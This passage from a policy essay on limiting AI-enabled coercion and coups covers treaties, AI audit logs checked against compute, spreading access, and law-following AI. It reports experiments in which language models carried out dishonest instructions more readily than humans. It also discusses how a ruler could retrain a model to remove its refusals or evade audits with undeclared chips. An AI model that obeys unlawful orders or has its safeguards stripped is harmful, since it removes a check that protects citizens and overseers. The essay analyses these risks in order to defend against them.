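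| Audit government use | An independent body checks what officials ask AI to do | Staff, delays and a greater risk of leaks | Officials can work off the record or ignore the findings |
| Spread access | Several holders can resist any one of them | Criminals and hostile states gain too | Equal models do not give equal power |

A cap on AI capability would apply equally to hospitals and armies, so nobody would have to tell their work apart. Al Ramiah and colleagues regard the nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, each with its own inspectorate, as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Neither fits a universal cap well. The nuclear treaty lets five countries keep their bombs. The chemical treaty binds all its members equally, but Dasdan notes that chemical weapons were often of little military use, so they were easier to give up. He also points out that thousands of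 people signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, but no pause followed. A cap makes most sense for someone who mainly fears superintelligence. It would do little about surveillance, since existing models can already read and sort messages.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how a technology is used when they cannot verify limits on the technology itself. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, an early example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, which was harder for others to observe. An AI agreement could similarly forbid attacks on hospitals or power grids, whatever software the attacker used.

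Vaynman and Volpe accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterward may be tolerable for a cyber attack that shuts down a port for a week, if investigators can trace it. It works badly for secret surveillance, because the people under surveillance may never find out. It fails against a successful coup, because the offender then controls the courts.

One way to contain power derived from AI is to control the other things coercion needs. Forethought wants Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. For autonomous weapons, it suggests limiting how much force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and building in limits on where the weapons work. It also wants rules for general-purpose models in the armed forces, where no specific ones exist yet. Forethought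 sees the annual defence and intelligence bills as an opportunity, because Congress has to pass them and adding provisions to them is easier than passing a separate law.

These controls would keep some of their value as models improved. A better model can't read phone records that the government doesn't hold, although it may infer some of what they contain from other sources. The controls would offer little protection against hacking.

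**Auditing government use.** Forethought proposes that agencies log all their AI use and keep the logs as official records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee, whistleblowers could take secret matters to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit national security agencies. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they write down their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. This is an advantage, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what produced its answer.

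Auditors would also need to know whether the logs were complete. They could compare the logged work with the computing time the agency used, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with its stock of nuclear material. If the logs covered only 9,000 of 10,000 hours, the agency would have to account for the rest. An agency with an undeclared set of chips could still evade this check, as Iraq evaded inspectors with its undeclared enrichment work.

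Forethought admits that rules may slow the government's adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy is pointless if the country loses to a foreign rival. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce capability very little. Logging probably reduces it less than requiring human approval of every decision. The incoming Democratic Congress has a political reason to examine how a Republican administration uses AI, but it would need members and staff who understand what they find.

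**Spreading access.** *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that neither concentrated nor widely spread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. The result also depends on who receives access. Publishing the weights of every model would give the same software to dissidents and to the secret police, who also have prisons. It would also help people who want to break into banks. Equality between states can be dangerous too. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz discusses, races between closely matched competitors posed particular dangers.

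The case for spreading access among institutions that are supposed to check one another is stronger. Forethought wants legislators and judges to use AI more, so that they can keep up with an automated executive branch. An army that bought its systems from several companies would be harder for any one chief executive to subvert. These measures do not give the public dangerous abilities, although each additional holder is another place where someone could steal a model.

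Legal limits on data and weapons, combined with auditors who can check them, are probably the best protection against the threat from a country's own officials. Both depend on courts and legislators who are still willing to act, so they need to be in place before a ruler can ignore them. Neither would restrain a foreign state. The only protections against that threat are a cap, rules on behaviour backed by retaliation, and good defences.

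### Electricity, cars and telephones

Police forces and armies also use electricity, computers and vehicles, and because nobody has ever separated the civilian kind from the coercive kind, democracies have relied on law. In the United States, legal limits on police surveillance have not made telephones or cars less useful to anyone else. The Supreme Court ruled in 1928 that federal agents could tap telephones without a warrant as long as they did not enter the suspect's property. It reversed itself in 1967, and Congress passed detailed rules on wiretapping the following year. In 2012 the Court ruled that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car was a search under the Constitution, and in 2018 it decided that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history.

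This is the strongest objection to the idea that inseparable technology is uncontrollable, and it largely succeeds against Dasdan's version because it shows that a society can limit coercive acts without limiting the technology. But the law took almost 40 years to adapt to wiretapping, and it worked only where judges were independent. East Germany also had telephones and cars, but few restraints on how its secret police used them.

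The cost of labour also reinforced the law's limits. In the 2012 case, Justice Samuel Alito observed that the greatest protections of privacy before computers had been practical ones, because following someone for weeks took so many officers that police rarely did it. A telephone tap needed somebody to listen. A police car made an officer faster but didn't replace him or affect whether he would obey an unlawful order. Computers replaced many filing clerks, so AI continues an older trend, but it goes further because it can also read, judge and, with weapons attached, use force.

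### When nobody is left to refuse

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got into the building and within hours voted to end it. Forethought notes that various commanders refused orders, and thinks this probably prevented something worse. The legislators and the crowd outside also mattered, so nobody can say exactly how much the refusals contributed.

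A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that an unlawful order must pass through k officers, and that each would independently refuse it with probability q. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each officer independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing an order, and one refusal is enough to stop it, five officers have a 67 per cent chance of stopping it and ten have an 89 per cent chance. Real officers watch one another, and a ruler can replace one who refuses, so the true figures would be lower. But if five copies of the same model replace the five officers, they will probably all make the same decision, and the chance of stopping the order falls back towards 20 per cent.

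Experiments suggest that machines may also be more obedient than people. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people delegate tasks in which cheating was possible. Language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Cheating in an experiment is very different from firing on a crowd, and newer models might refuse more often than those tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

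People were also more likely to cheat when they could give the machine a goal than when they had to set explicit rules. More than 80 per cent cheated when they could give a goal, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. A ruler could likewise tell a system to keep the capital quiet and let it choose the methods. He would never have to give an explicitly unlawful order to a subordinate who might object or testify later.

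Developers could train models to refuse illegal orders in the officers' place. Forethought supports "law-following AI", which would put the law above a user's instructions. At a minimum, it wants government systems to be barred from helping to overthrow the constitutional order. Somebody would have to decide which laws count and how sure a model must be that an order breaks one before it refuses. A well-trained model might refuse every time, which would make it more dependable than people. East Germany's secret police, for example, had no trouble finding staff.

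A ruler who wants obedient soldiers has to persuade or replace them one at a time, but a ruler who controls a model's weights may need to retrain it only once. OpenAI did something similar when it retrained GPT-5.6 Sol to accept advanced hacking requests from vetted users. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which are not trained to refuse requests, for testing and internal work. A reader of the coups report asked why these versions need to exist at all, and was told that companies could probably use safer models internally, remove the refusals only for particular tests and delete those weights afterwards.

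A trained refusal would therefore protect the public only if no single official could remove it. Congress could require several people from different institutions to approve any retraining, and could let an independent auditor compare the model in use with the approved one. A supplier that trains in refusals on its own risks having its model excluded from Pentagon work, since the D.C. Circuit has accepted trained restrictions as a ground for exclusion.
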